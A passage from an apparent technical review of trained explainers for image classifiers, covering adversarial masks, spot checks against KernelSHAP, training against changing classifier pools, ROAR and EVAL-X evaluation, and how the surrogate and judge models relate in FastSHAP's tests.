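1. Draw inputs at random from those the explainer handles in use. Add a separate sample from rare groups and from inputs with high uncertainty.
2. Run a slow estimator such as KernelSHAP on each input, with the same value function as the explainer. Increase the number of samples until two runs with different seeds nearly agree.
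3. Compare both the sizes and the ranking of the scores, and read the worst cases as well as the average.
4. Repeat the check when the target model or the inputs change.

If 2% of explanations are bad, 150 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one, since $0.98^{150}\approx 0.05$. At the speed Jethani and colleagues measured for KernelSHAP on CIFAR-10, these checks would take 69 minutes, a tenth of FastSHAP's training time. A 95% chance of finding a problem that affects one input in 1,000 would require about 3,000 random checks, so the separate sample from rare groups matters. On long texts, even the second step can be difficult because KernelSHAP converges slowly.

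The reference values must use the same value function as the explainer, or a difference in definition will be counted as an error. Napolitano and Cagliero found an average distance of 0.087 between FastSHAP's scores and exact Shapley values on the census data, while Jethani and colleagues found 0.023. The two studies used different target models and different references. Jethani and colleagues used FastSHAP's own value function, whereas Napolitano and Cagliero's exact values almost matched those from a version of KernelSHAP with marginal removal. Some of the larger distance may therefore come from the removal method.

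Ensembles, selective explanations and spot checks can reveal approximation error, but they can't reveal a misleading value function or removal method, because all the scores they compare depend on the same function and method.

Mask predictors have a similar problem. The slower method searches for the best mask on each image, and a mask predictor could agree closely with that search because both found the same adversarial mask.

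## Testing whether an explainer relies on adversarial masks

Adversarial masks are possible because a mask changes every pixel where its value is below 1. With photograph $X$, fill $A$ and mask $M$, the classifier receives $X\odot M + A\odot(1-M)$, which differs from the photograph by

$$(1-M)\odot(A-X).$$

A mask value of 0 replaces the pixel with the fill, and a value of 0.95 moves it a twentieth of the way there. If the fill is black, a pixel with a brightness of 160 out of 255 drops to 152, which few people would notice. Changes of this size can be enough to attack an image classifier. Fong and Vedaldi made adversarial images with changes limited to 8, presumably on the same scale. A mask with values between 0.95 and 1 therefore seems to keep the whole photograph, but its pattern can act as an attack. The mask that made a classifier miss Dabkowski and Gal's tabby cat caused little visible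 change.

A mask has less freedom than an ordinary attack. It has one value for all three colours of a pixel and can only move the pixel towards the fill, so the fill limits which patterns are possible. Blurring an evenly blue sky leaves it the same blue, so with a blur fill $A-X$ is close to zero there and no mask can create a pattern. A constant fill does allow patterns in the sky, and Fong and Vedaldi used one when their mask added sharp shapes there instead of deleting the pole. Mixing fills does not fully prevent such patterns. Their mask with swirls along the rim of a cup came from a search that applied constant, noise and blur fills jointly.

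Rewarding an explainer for destroying the prediction especially favours such patterns. Removing the marked region changes the photograph by $M\odot(A-X)$, so a mask with values between 0 and 0.05 leaves it almost intact. If the pattern still makes the classifier miss the cat, the destroying term is as low as it would be for a mask over the whole cat. The area penalty is lower too, because the average mask value is about 0.025, against 0.33 for a mask over a cat that fills a third of the photograph. A term for preserving the prediction discourages these patterns, since keeping only the marked region leaves an image that is about 97% fill at every pixel, in which the classifier can't recognise much.

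A mask of only zeros and ones can't make faint changes, but its choice of pixels can still mislead. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, show this with a linear classifier. Suppose six pixels contribute +3, −1, −1, +3, −1 and −1 to a score, for a total of 2, and a positive total means "ship". A mask that keeps only the four negative pixels gives −4, so the classifier rejects "ship" although every visible pixel is genuine. If masks must instead keep an unbroken run of three pixels, every permitted mask gives 1, so none can support the wrong answer. A run of two still could, so the mask also needs a minimum size. More generally, Gupta and colleagues prove that if the pixels are in shuffled order, then with high probability some sufficiently long run supports the classifier's answer and no sufficiently long run supports the opposite.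 This is a reason to prefer smooth masks regardless of how they look to people.

### Which explainers can exploit these patterns

Writing $E$ for the image with only the marked region kept, the part of a mask predictor's training gradient that comes from this image is, schematically,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial E}\cdot(X-A)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial\theta}.$$

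The second factor gives the direction in which to change each pixel to move the class score, which is the same direction adversarial attacks follow. The formula doesn't distinguish removing evidence from adding a pattern. The policy-gradient explainer of Pan and colleagues doesn't use this gradient, but it is still rewarded for any mask that happens to work. It can find misleading combinations of patches by trial and error, but it can't find faint patterns because it keeps or removes whole patches.

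For a regression explainer such as FastSHAP, the measured output $v(S)$ for a randomly drawn subset does not depend on the explainer's parameters, so changing the explainer cannot lower the target's output further. If the target responds strangely to a subset, the explainer lowers its loss by predicting that response, and finding more such subsets would not lower the loss.

The strange responses still affect the scores. Suppose the background contains no evidence for the class, but blacking out a bright patch of it creates a hard edge that lowers the class probability by 0.05, while blacking out a dark patch has no effect. If these drops add up, every bright patch gets a Shapley value of 0.05 instead of 0, and a perfect explainer reproduces these values. A deletion test with the same black fill will then score it higher for ranking the bright patches above the dark ones. Regression explainers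 can thus benefit from distortion in the test without having searched for it.

The argument also assumes that the explainer can't influence the measured effects and that nobody selects explainers by their deletion scores. ViaSHAP doesn't meet the first condition, because it has no separate target. The second matters because training twenty explainers and keeping the one with the best score is a small search. DeepFaith's random removals don't fully protect it, because it is also trained to imitate maps selected by faithfulness metrics.

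Random masks can also be harmful. Hase and colleagues drew many random sets of words and found some that made a language model overconfident. If such a set is drawn while FastSHAP is training, its effect should be diluted, because it is one measurement among many and is spread over all the features in the set. The loss functions seem to support this, but the experiments below tested mask predictors and searches on single images, not regression explainers. A direct test would train a mask predictor and a regression explainer on the same classifier with the same fill, then compare how much of each one's effect remains when the fill changes.

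### Is a shared network safer than a search on each image?

Dabkowski and Gal argue that a mask optimised for one image overfits to it, and that adversarial patterns can then be prevented only by a large smoothness penalty, which blurs the mask. They expect that making a network produce masks for many images with the same parameters will act as a regulariser. This is plausible, because the most effective perturbation differs from image to image and is hard to produce in a single pass.

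Gupta and colleagues ran a test that bears on this. They request a mask for a *wrong* class and check whether the classifier accepts it. Let $f$ be the probability of a class for the full image. Let $g$ be its average probability as pixels appear on a grey background in the order given by the mask, which is the area under an insertion curve. They define

$$\text{completeness}=\min\Big\{\frac{g}{f},1\Big\},\qquad \text{soundness}=\min\Big\{\frac{f}{g},1\Big\}.$$

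Completeness is low if the mask can't support a class that the classifier predicted. Soundness is low if the mask makes a class look more probable than it was. Lower limits on $g$ and $f$ prevent negligible probabilities from dominating. The classifier gave one ImageNet photograph a probability of 0.13 for "desktop computer". A mask optimised for that class with a weak smoothness penalty raised the average probability to 0.29, so its soundness was about 0.45. With a penalty ten times as strong, the average was 0.15.

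In a much worse case on CIFAR-10, a classifier gave a picture of a bird a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". A mask optimised for "frog" raised the probability of "frog" to an average of 0.71, even with a smoothness penalty.

The main comparison used 1,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and took the worst class for each photograph. It included the mask network that Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained against changing classifiers in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*.

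| Method | Masks come from | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi | Search on each image | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | Shared network | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Phang and colleagues | Shared network | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Search on each image | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Same, with a full-resolution mask | Search on each image | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Same, with a weaker smoothness penalty | Search on each image | 0.87 | 0.65 |
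| Random scores | | 0.38 | 0.69 |

The shared network does better in the first two rows, but the comparison favours it. Dabkowski and Gal trained their explainer to output empty masks for absent classes, rather than masks that support a wrong answer. The network of Phang and colleagues returns the same mask for every class. Gupta and colleagues call this cheating, and the same trick considerably raised the soundness of their own method. Even without the trick, their search on single images matched the shared networks as long as the mask was coarse and the smoothness penalty strong, but at full resolution it did worse than random scores. Smoothness and resolution may therefore matter more than whether images share a network.

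Żołna and colleagues provide a stronger counterexample. They trained a shared mask network against a fixed ResNet-50, without a smoothness penalty. The loss rewarded masks that left the classifier uncertain once the marked region was removed, and it penalised mask area. The resulting masks were adversarial, with a localisation error of 53.5%. The network produced masks at 56 × 56 before enlargement, the same resolution as Dabkowski and Gal's, so coarseness alone did not prevent adversarial masks. When the loss instead rewarded wrong answers, which a mask can produce just by changing the prediction from one dog breed to another, the error rose to 75.9%.

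A shared network can learn adversarial masks across a whole dataset. Dabkowski and Gal used a smoothness penalty, varying fills and a term for preserving the prediction alongside their network, so their results don't show how much the network itself contributed. Stalder and colleagues kept the smoothness penalty to avoid artifacts.

### Training against a changing classifier

Żołna and colleagues proposed to keep training the classifier together with the mask network. Each round has four steps.

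1. Train the classifier a little further, with half of the loss from complete images and half from images without the marked regions.
2. Add this version to a pool of earlier ones, and discard some versions to keep the pool small.
3. Draw a classifier from the pool, taking the newest half of the time.
4. Train the mask network to make this classifier uncertain once the marked region is gone, with a penalty on the area of the mask.

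A pattern that fools the classifier soon stops working because the classifier trains on images that contain it, but removing the evidence still works because the classifier can't learn to use evidence that is no longer there. The localisation error fell from 53.5% to 36.1%, and ten training runs all gave errors between 36.0% and 36.3%. The masks were also smoother, with total variation falling from 7,000 to 2,500, although the loss still had no smoothness penalty.

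The benefit seems to come much more from the continued training than from the variety of classifiers in the pool. Using only the newest classifier gave an error of 36.5%, while switching between the newest and the original gave 41.3%.

Phang and colleagues tested how much of this benefit remains with a better loss. They trained mask networks on ImageNet against a fixed ResNet-50 or a changing pool, and tuned the area and smoothness penalties and the learning rate for each setting. Their networks don't receive a class label. The table shows percentage localisation errors on 50,000 photographs held out from the training set. Marking the whole image gives an error of 50.9%.

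| What the loss rewards | Fixed classifier | Changing pool |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty after removal | 39.7 | 34.3 |
| A low class probability after removal | 41.2 | 34.0 |
| Recognition from the kept region | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| Recognition and uncertainty | 35.7 | 33.4 |
| Recognition and a low class probability | 38.0 | 33.8 |

Some row labels may be swapped in the first three entries for the fixed classifier. According to the paper's text, the explainer that learned from the kept region has the best crop score among the single objectives, but in the table the best score belongs to the one that lowers the class probability. The three errors are so close that their order hardly matters. Whichever way the labels are assigned, the pool improves the results for the two removal objectives by 5 to 7 points and changes the result for the kept region by less than one point.

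These results fit the mechanism, since a removal objective alone rewards faint patterns that leave the image almost intact, and a changing classifier makes those patterns useless. Adding the reward for recognition blocks many of them even with a fixed classifier, and the pool's advantage shrinks to 2.3 points. On ImageNet's official validation photographs, the best explainers of each kind scored 39.7% and 35.8%, so the pool still helped, but the gap is far smaller than the 17 points that Żołna and colleagues found without a smoothness penalty or a reward for recognition. Good regularisation and a loss with both terms seem to prevent much of the problem even when the classifier stays fixed.

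Localisation error is also an insensitive test for adversarial masks, because scattered pixels can fit the same box as a solid region. With the last loss in the table and a fixed classifier, mask values averaged 11.6% and the pixel-by-pixel overlap score (F1) was 23.6. With the pool, mask values averaged 52.1% and F1 was 64.7, but localisation error differed by only 4.2 points between the two setups.

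### Filling the gaps, and ten photographs per class

Filling the removed region with a generative model should make it harder for an explainer to use adversarial patterns, since the image no longer contains the mask's edges or a flat colour. Phang and colleagues tried two generative models and a blurred fill. They trained all the explainers in this comparison on both recognition and uncertainty.

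| Fill during training | Fixed classifier | Changing pool |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 36.1 | 33.2 |
| Blur | 36.2 | 34.2 |
| Generative model CA-GAN | 39.4 | 33.6 |
| Generative model DFNet | 39.6 | 38.7 |

No fill gave a lower error than zeros. With a fixed classifier, both generative models raised the error by more than 3 points. This may be because they restore part of the object from what remains, just as a filler can put back the snow behind a husky. With the same classifier, the crop score (lower is better) improved slightly from 0.04 to −0.03 under DFNet but worsened to 0.11 under CA-GAN. The boxes alone therefore can't establish that generative fills make explanations worse.

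Training the mask network on only ten photographs per class, or 10,000 in all, raised the localisation error by just 0.7 points. The network takes the classifier's internal activations as input, and most of the useful information is in the late layers. Using only the last two of five blocks, it did about as well as with all five, with errors of 36.1% for the fixed classifier and 33.2% for the pool. Using only the first block, the errors were 48.2% and 71.9%. The late layers probably already show roughly where the object is, so the mask network has little to learn.

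This result is convenient for anyone with a limited budget, and it suggests a simple precaution, which is to have the network read only late layers. The last block has only 7 × 7 positions, which should make it harder for the network to fit a fine pattern to a photograph's texture. But if so few examples are enough, the network may mostly be learning to outline objects, whether or not the classifier used all of each object.

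### What the pool does to the question

A mask network trained against a fixed classifier is supposed to show what that classifier uses, while one trained against a pool of classifiers learns to find everything that any classifier could use. Żołna and colleagues illustrate the difference with images made of two identical copies side by side. One classifier may use only the left copy and another only the right, with equal accuracy. A mask for the first classifier should cover the left half, but a mask that works against both has to cover the whole image.

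A classifier might recognise huskies entirely by the snow around them. The mask network first learns to cover the snow. The classifier then trains on photographs without snow and learns to recognise the dog's face, so the mask has to cover the dog as well. An auditor could no longer tell from the finished mask that the original classifier ignored the dog. As expected, average mask values in the experiments of Phang and colleagues were higher for the pool of classifiers than for the fixed classifier. With rewards for recognition and uncertainty, the average was 47.1% for the pool and 35.5% for the fixed classifier.

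Żołna and colleagues see this as an advantage because they want to find all the evidence in an image. In a medical scan, for instance, a doctor may want to see every region that could affect the diagnosis. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may be inadequate for interpreting one specific classifier.

It also makes the localisation results harder to interpret, because boxes around whole objects favour a method that marks all usable evidence. Some of the pool's advantage may therefore reflect a difference in what the methods are meant to mark.

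If the changing classifiers were trained to reproduce the target's outputs instead of the correct labels, as FastSHAP's surrogate is, they would at least retain the target's mistakes. This wouldn't solve the problem of the two copies, because a surrogate would learn to use both copies.

### A checking procedure

Someone with a finished explainer can test it without training a pool by applying its masks with different fills and comparing how much the average probability of the predicted class drops. Dividing each drop by the drop for an image that is all fill makes fills comparable even when the classifier reacts differently to each of them. Fong and Vedaldi rescale probabilities in much the same way. Suppose the masks lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.05 with the original fill, and an image that is all fill gets 0.01. The masks then achieve 0.85 of a possible drop of 0.89, or 96%. If another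 fill gives 0.70 for the masked image and 0.02 for the fill alone, the masks achieve only 23% of the possible drop, so most of the original effect depended on the fill.

| Check | If little changes | If a lot changes |
|---|---|---|
| Use a fill that was absent from training | The location of the mask probably matters | The effect depended on the old fill |
| Blur the mask, then round its values to 0 or 1 | Faint and fine patterns are unnecessary | Such a pattern caused the effect, or the evidence itself is very fine |
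| Crop to the region instead of masking | The region contains enough evidence | The mask's pattern mattered, or the crop lost useful context |
| Apply the mask with a second classifier | Both use this evidence, or the same pattern fools both | The pattern is specific to the target, or the classifiers use different evidence |
| Randomise the target's weights and retrain the explainer | The explainer outlines objects whatever the target does | The masks depend on the target, as adversarial masks also would |

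Fong and Vedaldi combined the first two checks. They blurred their masks further, rounded them at a range of thresholds and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with constant, noise and blur fills. The class probability fell quickly with all three fills, which is good evidence that the masks cover regions that matter.

The new fill has to be unlike those used in training. Dabkowski and Gal's explainer was trained with blur and noisy colours, so pixels from an unrelated photograph would be a better test. Even then, testing one new fill isn't enough. Gupta and colleagues optimised their CIFAR-10 masks with other photographs as the fill, and the "frog" mask still worked with grey. For text, *ICE* (2026) recommends more than one way of removing words because each creates its own artifacts. With language models, it uses both deletion and replacement with words from other texts, after filtering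 out words that give away the label.

Changing the fill is also the most useful check for regression explainers, since distortion in their scores comes from the masked inputs. With vision transformers, one can leave out the masked tokens instead of filling them. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian (2023) notes that this makes the model insensitive to the mask's fill colour and shape, and proposes layer masking to bring much of this benefit to convolutional networks. The choice of which patches to leave out can still mislead a transformer.

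Rounding exposes the faintest patterns, because a mask with no value above 0.05 becomes empty. But Żołna and colleagues rounded their masks before testing them on other classifiers, and the adversarial ones still worked. Blurring can also erase real features that are thin, such as a cat's whiskers. On CIFAR-10, Gupta and colleagues raised soundness from 0.17 to 0.57 by strengthening the smoothness penalty, but completeness fell from 0.92 to 0.77.

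They also question whether an artifact is a flaw, because a pattern that looks odd to a person may matter to the network. Fong and Vedaldi agree that artifacts reveal something about a network, but they want to describe its behaviour under normal conditions, where images with artifacts almost never occur. Their standard is more useful for explaining why a classifier labelled an actual photograph as it did.

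Cropping keeps the mask's pattern out of the classifier's input, but the score needs a baseline. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, a plain blob in the centre of every image got a crop score of −0.97, better than Dabkowski and Gal's −0.85, because the objects tend to be in the middle. An explainer's crop should therefore score better than a centred crop of the same size.

A crop tests only whether the region is sufficient for the prediction. To test whether the prediction depends on the region, one can blur everything inside a box around it, as Fong and Vedaldi did with a photograph of a truck. Blurring a box based on their mask greatly lowered the predicted probability of "truck". Blurring the back bumper, which another attribution method had highlighted, raised that probability from 0.717 to 0.850.

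Testing masks on a second classifier gives the most ambiguous result. Żołna and colleagues tried masks on 37 convolutional networks, and most of these failed to recognise the images after removal even when the masks were adversarial. A mask's success on other networks is therefore weak evidence that it is good. Filling the removed regions with a simple algorithm that extends the neighbouring pixels did separate adversarial masks from good ones. Accuracy rose dramatically for the masks trained against a fixed classifier, but not for those trained against changing classifiers. The rise means that plenty of evidence had remained in the image.

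As with P-TAME, randomising the target's weights is informative only if the explainer is then retrained on the randomised target. Without retraining, the masks from Dabkowski and Gal's explainer would stay the same. Phang and colleagues' mask network takes the target's activations as input, so its masks would probably change even without retraining, simply because that input had become meaningless. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem because they search for a mask separately for each image, and their masks did become incoherent when they randomised the target.

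If the explainer can produce a mask for any class, one can also request a mask for a class that isn't in the image and check whether the classifier then detects that class in the masked image. An explainer that learned to return empty masks for absent classes may pass without being tested properly. Stalder and colleagues' test with cats and dogs, which applies the wrong class's mask, is less useful here because if the classifier still recognises the animal, the fault is usually that the mask is too large rather than that it forms an adversarial pattern.

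## Judging an explainer by retraining the model

Trying several fills can expose a mask that works with only one of them, but the classifier still receives images unlike those it was trained on. A retraining test trains the classifier on the masked images. If its accuracy is still low after retraining, the removed pixels probably held information that the remaining ones lack.

### Remove and retrain

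Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR for this purpose. It works as follows.

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the masked training images, and measure its accuracy on the masked test images.
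4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
5. Do the same with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed.

A good attribution makes the accuracy fall quickly, and it should at least do better than a random ranking.

Testing one attribution method on one dataset takes 25 trainings, with five repeats at each of five removal levels. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on ImageNet, the bird photographs of Birdsnap and the dishes of Food 101. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest, but it barely separated the methods. Together, the two tests took 2,700 trainings of a ResNet-50.

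ROAR also needs attributions for every training and test image, about 1.33 million for ImageNet. At the speeds Jethani and colleagues measured on ImageNette, FastSHAP would explain them all in under an hour, while KernelSHAP with a surrogate would take about a year and a half. Trained explainers are therefore much easier to evaluate with ROAR than the slow methods they replace.

Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, but note that the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, uses it on the small images of CIFAR-10. Cai and colleagues reduce the computation about a hundredfold by fine-tuning only the classifier's last layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs.

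The clearest argument for retraining comes from the test with randomly ranked pixels. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. This suggests that about 63 of the 76 points the ordinary network lost were due to its unfamiliarity with the masked images, and only 13 to missing information.

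The gradient methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) all did worse than the random ranking at every removal level on all three datasets, although they had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of each image, didn't help. Two variants of SmoothGrad, which average the squared maps or take their variance, did far better than random. Cai and colleagues reproduced the poor results for gradient methods but attributed them largely to how ROAR treats negative scores. None of the 18 methods was a trained explainer.

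Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Removing these 12 quickly ruined the accuracy of a fixed linear model, but retrained models lost no accuracy until the removal reached the informative features. They conclude that a test without retraining can give a good score to a completely wrong ranking.

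That conclusion is a little too strong. All 16 features in the data share a large random disturbance, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to subtract it from the other four. The fixed model therefore depends on the 12 features, and its accuracy falls without them because the disturbance is no longer cancelled. A retrained model can cancel it using the four informative features alone. So the ranking is wrong about where the information is, which is what ROAR tests, but much less wrong about what the fixed model uses, which is what an auditor of a particular classifier usually wants to know.

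### Mask predictors under ROAR

Phang and colleagues tested two of their mask networks with ROAR. They removed increasing shares of the top-ranked pixels from ImageNet photographs and trained new ResNet-50s on the altered images. Accuracy fell steeply for both mask networks, but it fell further for the one trained against a changing pool of classifiers than for the one trained against a fixed classifier.

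The steep fall in accuracy after retraining means that the second network's masks cover regions with real information about the class. Purely adversarial masks would leave most of that information in the image, and a new classifier would learn to use it and stay accurate. But a network that simply outlined the main object would also pass this test, so the result doesn't show that the original classifier used those regions.

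The pool's advantage is harder to interpret, because ROAR closely resembles the pool's own training. In both, a classifier learns from images without the marked regions, and a mask does well if it leaves that classifier nothing to use. If the classifier being explained recognises huskies only by the snow, a mask over both snow and dog would therefore score better than the correct mask, which covers only the snow.

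The larger masks of the pool's network can't explain the result directly, since ROAR removes the same share of pixels for both networks. But most mask values lie close to 0 or 1, so when ROAR removes only the top 10%, the outcome depends on tiny differences among values near 1. The larger removal levels are probably more informative here.

### One evaluation model for every explainer

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues propose a much cheaper test called EVAL-X. It trains a single evaluation model on randomly masked inputs, hiding each feature with probability one half, and then uses this model to score any number of explainers. With $r$ for the random mask and $y$ for the correct label, training maximises

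$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x,r))\big].$$

The best possible evaluation model outputs the probability of each label given the visible features, for much the same reason that the best surrogate outputs the target's average prediction. Comparing eight explainers at five removal levels takes one training run instead of 200. The test requires attributions only for the test images.

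*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) calls EVAL-X a variation of ROAR, but the two differ importantly in their training masks. ROAR trains its new network on the explainer's own masks, so the network can learn to predict the label from a mask's shape. EVAL-X prevents this by drawing its training masks independently of the image.

Jethani and colleagues used it on explainers that are each trained together with a predictor. The explainer selects a few pixels, and the predictor learns to classify the image from those pixels alone. The table shows the results on handwritten digits, in per cent.

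| Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the evaluation model |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X selected only one pixel from each image of a digit. Its explainer recognised the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's position, which the predictor learned to decode. The evaluation model had never learned this code, so it did about as well as chance.

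Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X as a remedy. It trains its predictor on random masks, with the same objective as the evaluation model, so we would expect it to score well. They also ran a check that involved no model, in which two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they provided enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X got an average rank of 1.08, and the next-best method got 2.29.

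### How good is the evaluation model?

A single network has to handle every possible mask, and it may handle some of them badly. Jethani and colleagues checked this on three artificial datasets with 11 features, few enough to train a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The evaluation model always gave lower scores than the separate models, but never by more than 0.027. REAL-X ranked first under both methods, although INVASE and L2X swapped places at the bottom on one dataset.

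The same check is impossible for images, and there the training masks cause a less obvious problem. If an image has 196 blocks and each is hidden with probability one half, nearly all training masks hide between 39% and 61% of them. The evaluation model therefore almost never trains on an image with 90% of its blocks hidden. Its inputs at both ends of a removal curve are again out-of-distribution, at least in the number of visible blocks.

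The digit test is an extreme case of this problem, because the evaluation model trained with about half of the 784 pixels visible and then had to classify L2X's images from one pixel. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because no classifier could identify a digit from a single pixel with anything like 96% accuracy unless the choice of pixel gave away the answer. For methods that keep more pixels, the scores could be more distorted. A simple remedy is to pick the number of hidden blocks first, with every number equally likely, and then choose which blocks to hide. Covert and colleagues do this when they fine-tune their vision transformers on masked images.

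### Inclusion and exclusion scores

For the image tests of FastSHAP, Jethani and colleagues made only one change to the evaluation model, training it to reproduce the target model's output instead of the correct label. It therefore keeps the target's mistakes and gives more information about the target than a model trained on labels would.

They divided each image into 196 blocks and ranked the blocks with eight attribution methods. The exclusion curve shows how often the evaluation model still gives the target's original prediction as the top-ranked blocks are removed. The inclusion curve shows the same when only the top-ranked blocks are visible. The scores are the areas under these curves, measured on 1,000 images. A good attribution has a low exclusion score and a high inclusion score.

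| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion | CIFAR-10 inclusion | ImageNette exclusion | ImageNette inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP with a surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP with zero fill | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
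| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

FastSHAP had the best exclusion score on both datasets, though Grad-CAM came within 0.01 of it on ImageNette without any training. KernelSHAP with a surrogate had the best inclusion scores. Jethani and colleagues repeated the test with the log odds of the predicted class and got roughly the same ranking.

The table has no random ranking, but comparing the inclusion and exclusion scores partly makes up for this. Keeping a random 30% of the blocks is the same as removing a random 70%, so a random ranking gets equal inclusion and exclusion scores on average. The gap between the two scores therefore shows how well a method separates important blocks from unimportant ones. On CIFAR-10, the gap is 0.36 for FastSHAP and 0.02 for SmoothGrad, which barely separates them.

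### CXPlain's two results

CXPlain had the lowest inclusion score on both datasets, although in Schwab and Karlen's own masking test it had matched the best competing method on digits and beaten it on photographs. The two studies differ in much more than whether the scoring classifier was trained on masked images, so the contrast doesn't show that CXPlain did well in their test by exploiting the unchanged classifier.

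| | Schwab and Karlen's test | FastSHAP's test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The unchanged target | A model trained on masked images |
| What disappears | Top-ranked pixels only | Top-ranked blocks, or all the others |
| Amount removed | 10% or 30% | Everything from 0% to 100% |
| Measure | Fall in log odds | Agreement with the original prediction |
| Task | Two classes | Ten classes |
| Target | ResNet-20 or ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
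| Explainer | U-Net or plain network | Modified ResNet-50 |
| Test images | 100 per task | 1,000 per dataset |

Schwab and Karlen only removed top-ranked pixels, so their result is best compared with the exclusion score in the second row. On that score, CXPlain came fifth of eight on CIFAR-10 and third on ImageNette. It clearly beat DeepSHAP, its closest rival on the digits, on both datasets. Most of the apparent collapse comes from the inclusion score, which has no counterpart in the earlier study. The confidence intervals of CXPlain and SmoothGrad on the inclusion score overlap on both datasets, so the last place is uncertain.

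CXPlain's training might explain why it does worse on inclusion. It learns what happens when a single block is removed from an otherwise complete image, while an inclusion curve starts with nearly everything hidden. A result for vision transformers suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Covert and colleagues removed patches one at a time and used the measured effects directly as the attribution. On ImageNette, this had an insertion score of 0.969, compared with 0.951 for a random order, and ranked third among the 11 methods in their main comparison. Removing one patch at a time can evidently produce a reasonable inclusion ranking. Normalising the effects or learning to predict them may have made CXPlain's ranking worse, though the different network and measure of effect could also account for some of the contrast.

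A fair test of whether CXPlain exploits unfamiliar inputs would keep the explainer, the images and the fill fixed and change only the model that scores the masked images. If CXPlain ranked lower when a model trained on masked images replaced the target model, the unfamiliar inputs would be the likely reason. Jethani and colleagues report scores from only one model for each image, so their table can't show whether this happens.

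### Separating the value function from the estimator

The two versions of KernelSHAP allow a cleaner comparison because they use the same sampling procedure and differ only in the value function. One runs the original classifier on images with zeros in the hidden blocks, and the other queries a surrogate trained on masked images. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate improved the exclusion score from 0.64 to 0.54 and the inclusion score from 0.78 to 0.86. On ImageNette, it improved the exclusion score by 0.07 and the inclusion score by 0.05. These differences are larger than the gaps between many of the competing methods.

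FastSHAP and KernelSHAP with a surrogate estimate the same Shapley values, apart from a constant shift that doesn't affect the ranking. On CIFAR-10, FastSHAP did better on exclusion (0.42 against 0.54) and worse on inclusion (0.78 against 0.86), and the confidence intervals are far apart on both scores. The scores therefore don't simply track closeness to the exact Shapley values, because the more accurate method would then have done better on both.

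The shape of the maps may be the reason. Jethani and colleagues describe KernelSHAP's maps as noisy, while FastSHAP's highlight whole objects. Removing a connected region takes away most of an object at once, which lowers the exclusion score, whereas removing scattered blocks leaves pieces of the object visible. Scattered blocks do better on inclusion, perhaps because small pieces of several parts identify an object better than a close view of one part. They also look more like the random masks on which the evaluation model was trained.

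This explanation would be easy to test by smoothing KernelSHAP's maps before ranking the blocks. If the exclusion score improved and the inclusion score got worse, some of FastSHAP's lead on exclusion would come from smoothness rather than more accurate attributions. Ranking blocks by distance from the centre of the image would be another useful control, because that ranking is smooth and ignores the classifier.

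### When the surrogate and the judge are nearly the same model

FastSHAP learns from a surrogate model, and the evaluation model used to score its explanations is nearly the same as that surrogate. Jethani and colleagues train both with the same loss to match the target model's output on masked images. The only difference they mention is how they draw the masks. They draw every subset of image blocks with equal probability for the evaluation model, but use the Shapley kernel for the surrogate. With 196 blocks, 62% of the kernel's draws either hide or keep fewer than a tenth of the blocks.

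Some agreement between the model FastSHAP learns from and the evaluation model is legitimate. With unlimited data and perfect training, the two models would give the same outputs, and FastSHAP would deserve credit for explaining them well. But real networks make errors, and two networks with the same training are likely to share them. Suppose both predict "church" too readily when only sky is visible. FastSHAP then learns to give the sky a high score for "church", and this raises its result under the evaluation model. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients explain the original classifier, so they don't benefit from this error.

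KernelSHAP with a surrogate has the same advantage, which weakens the comparison with KernelSHAP without one. The surrogate may improve results partly by handling missing blocks better and partly by matching the judge more closely.

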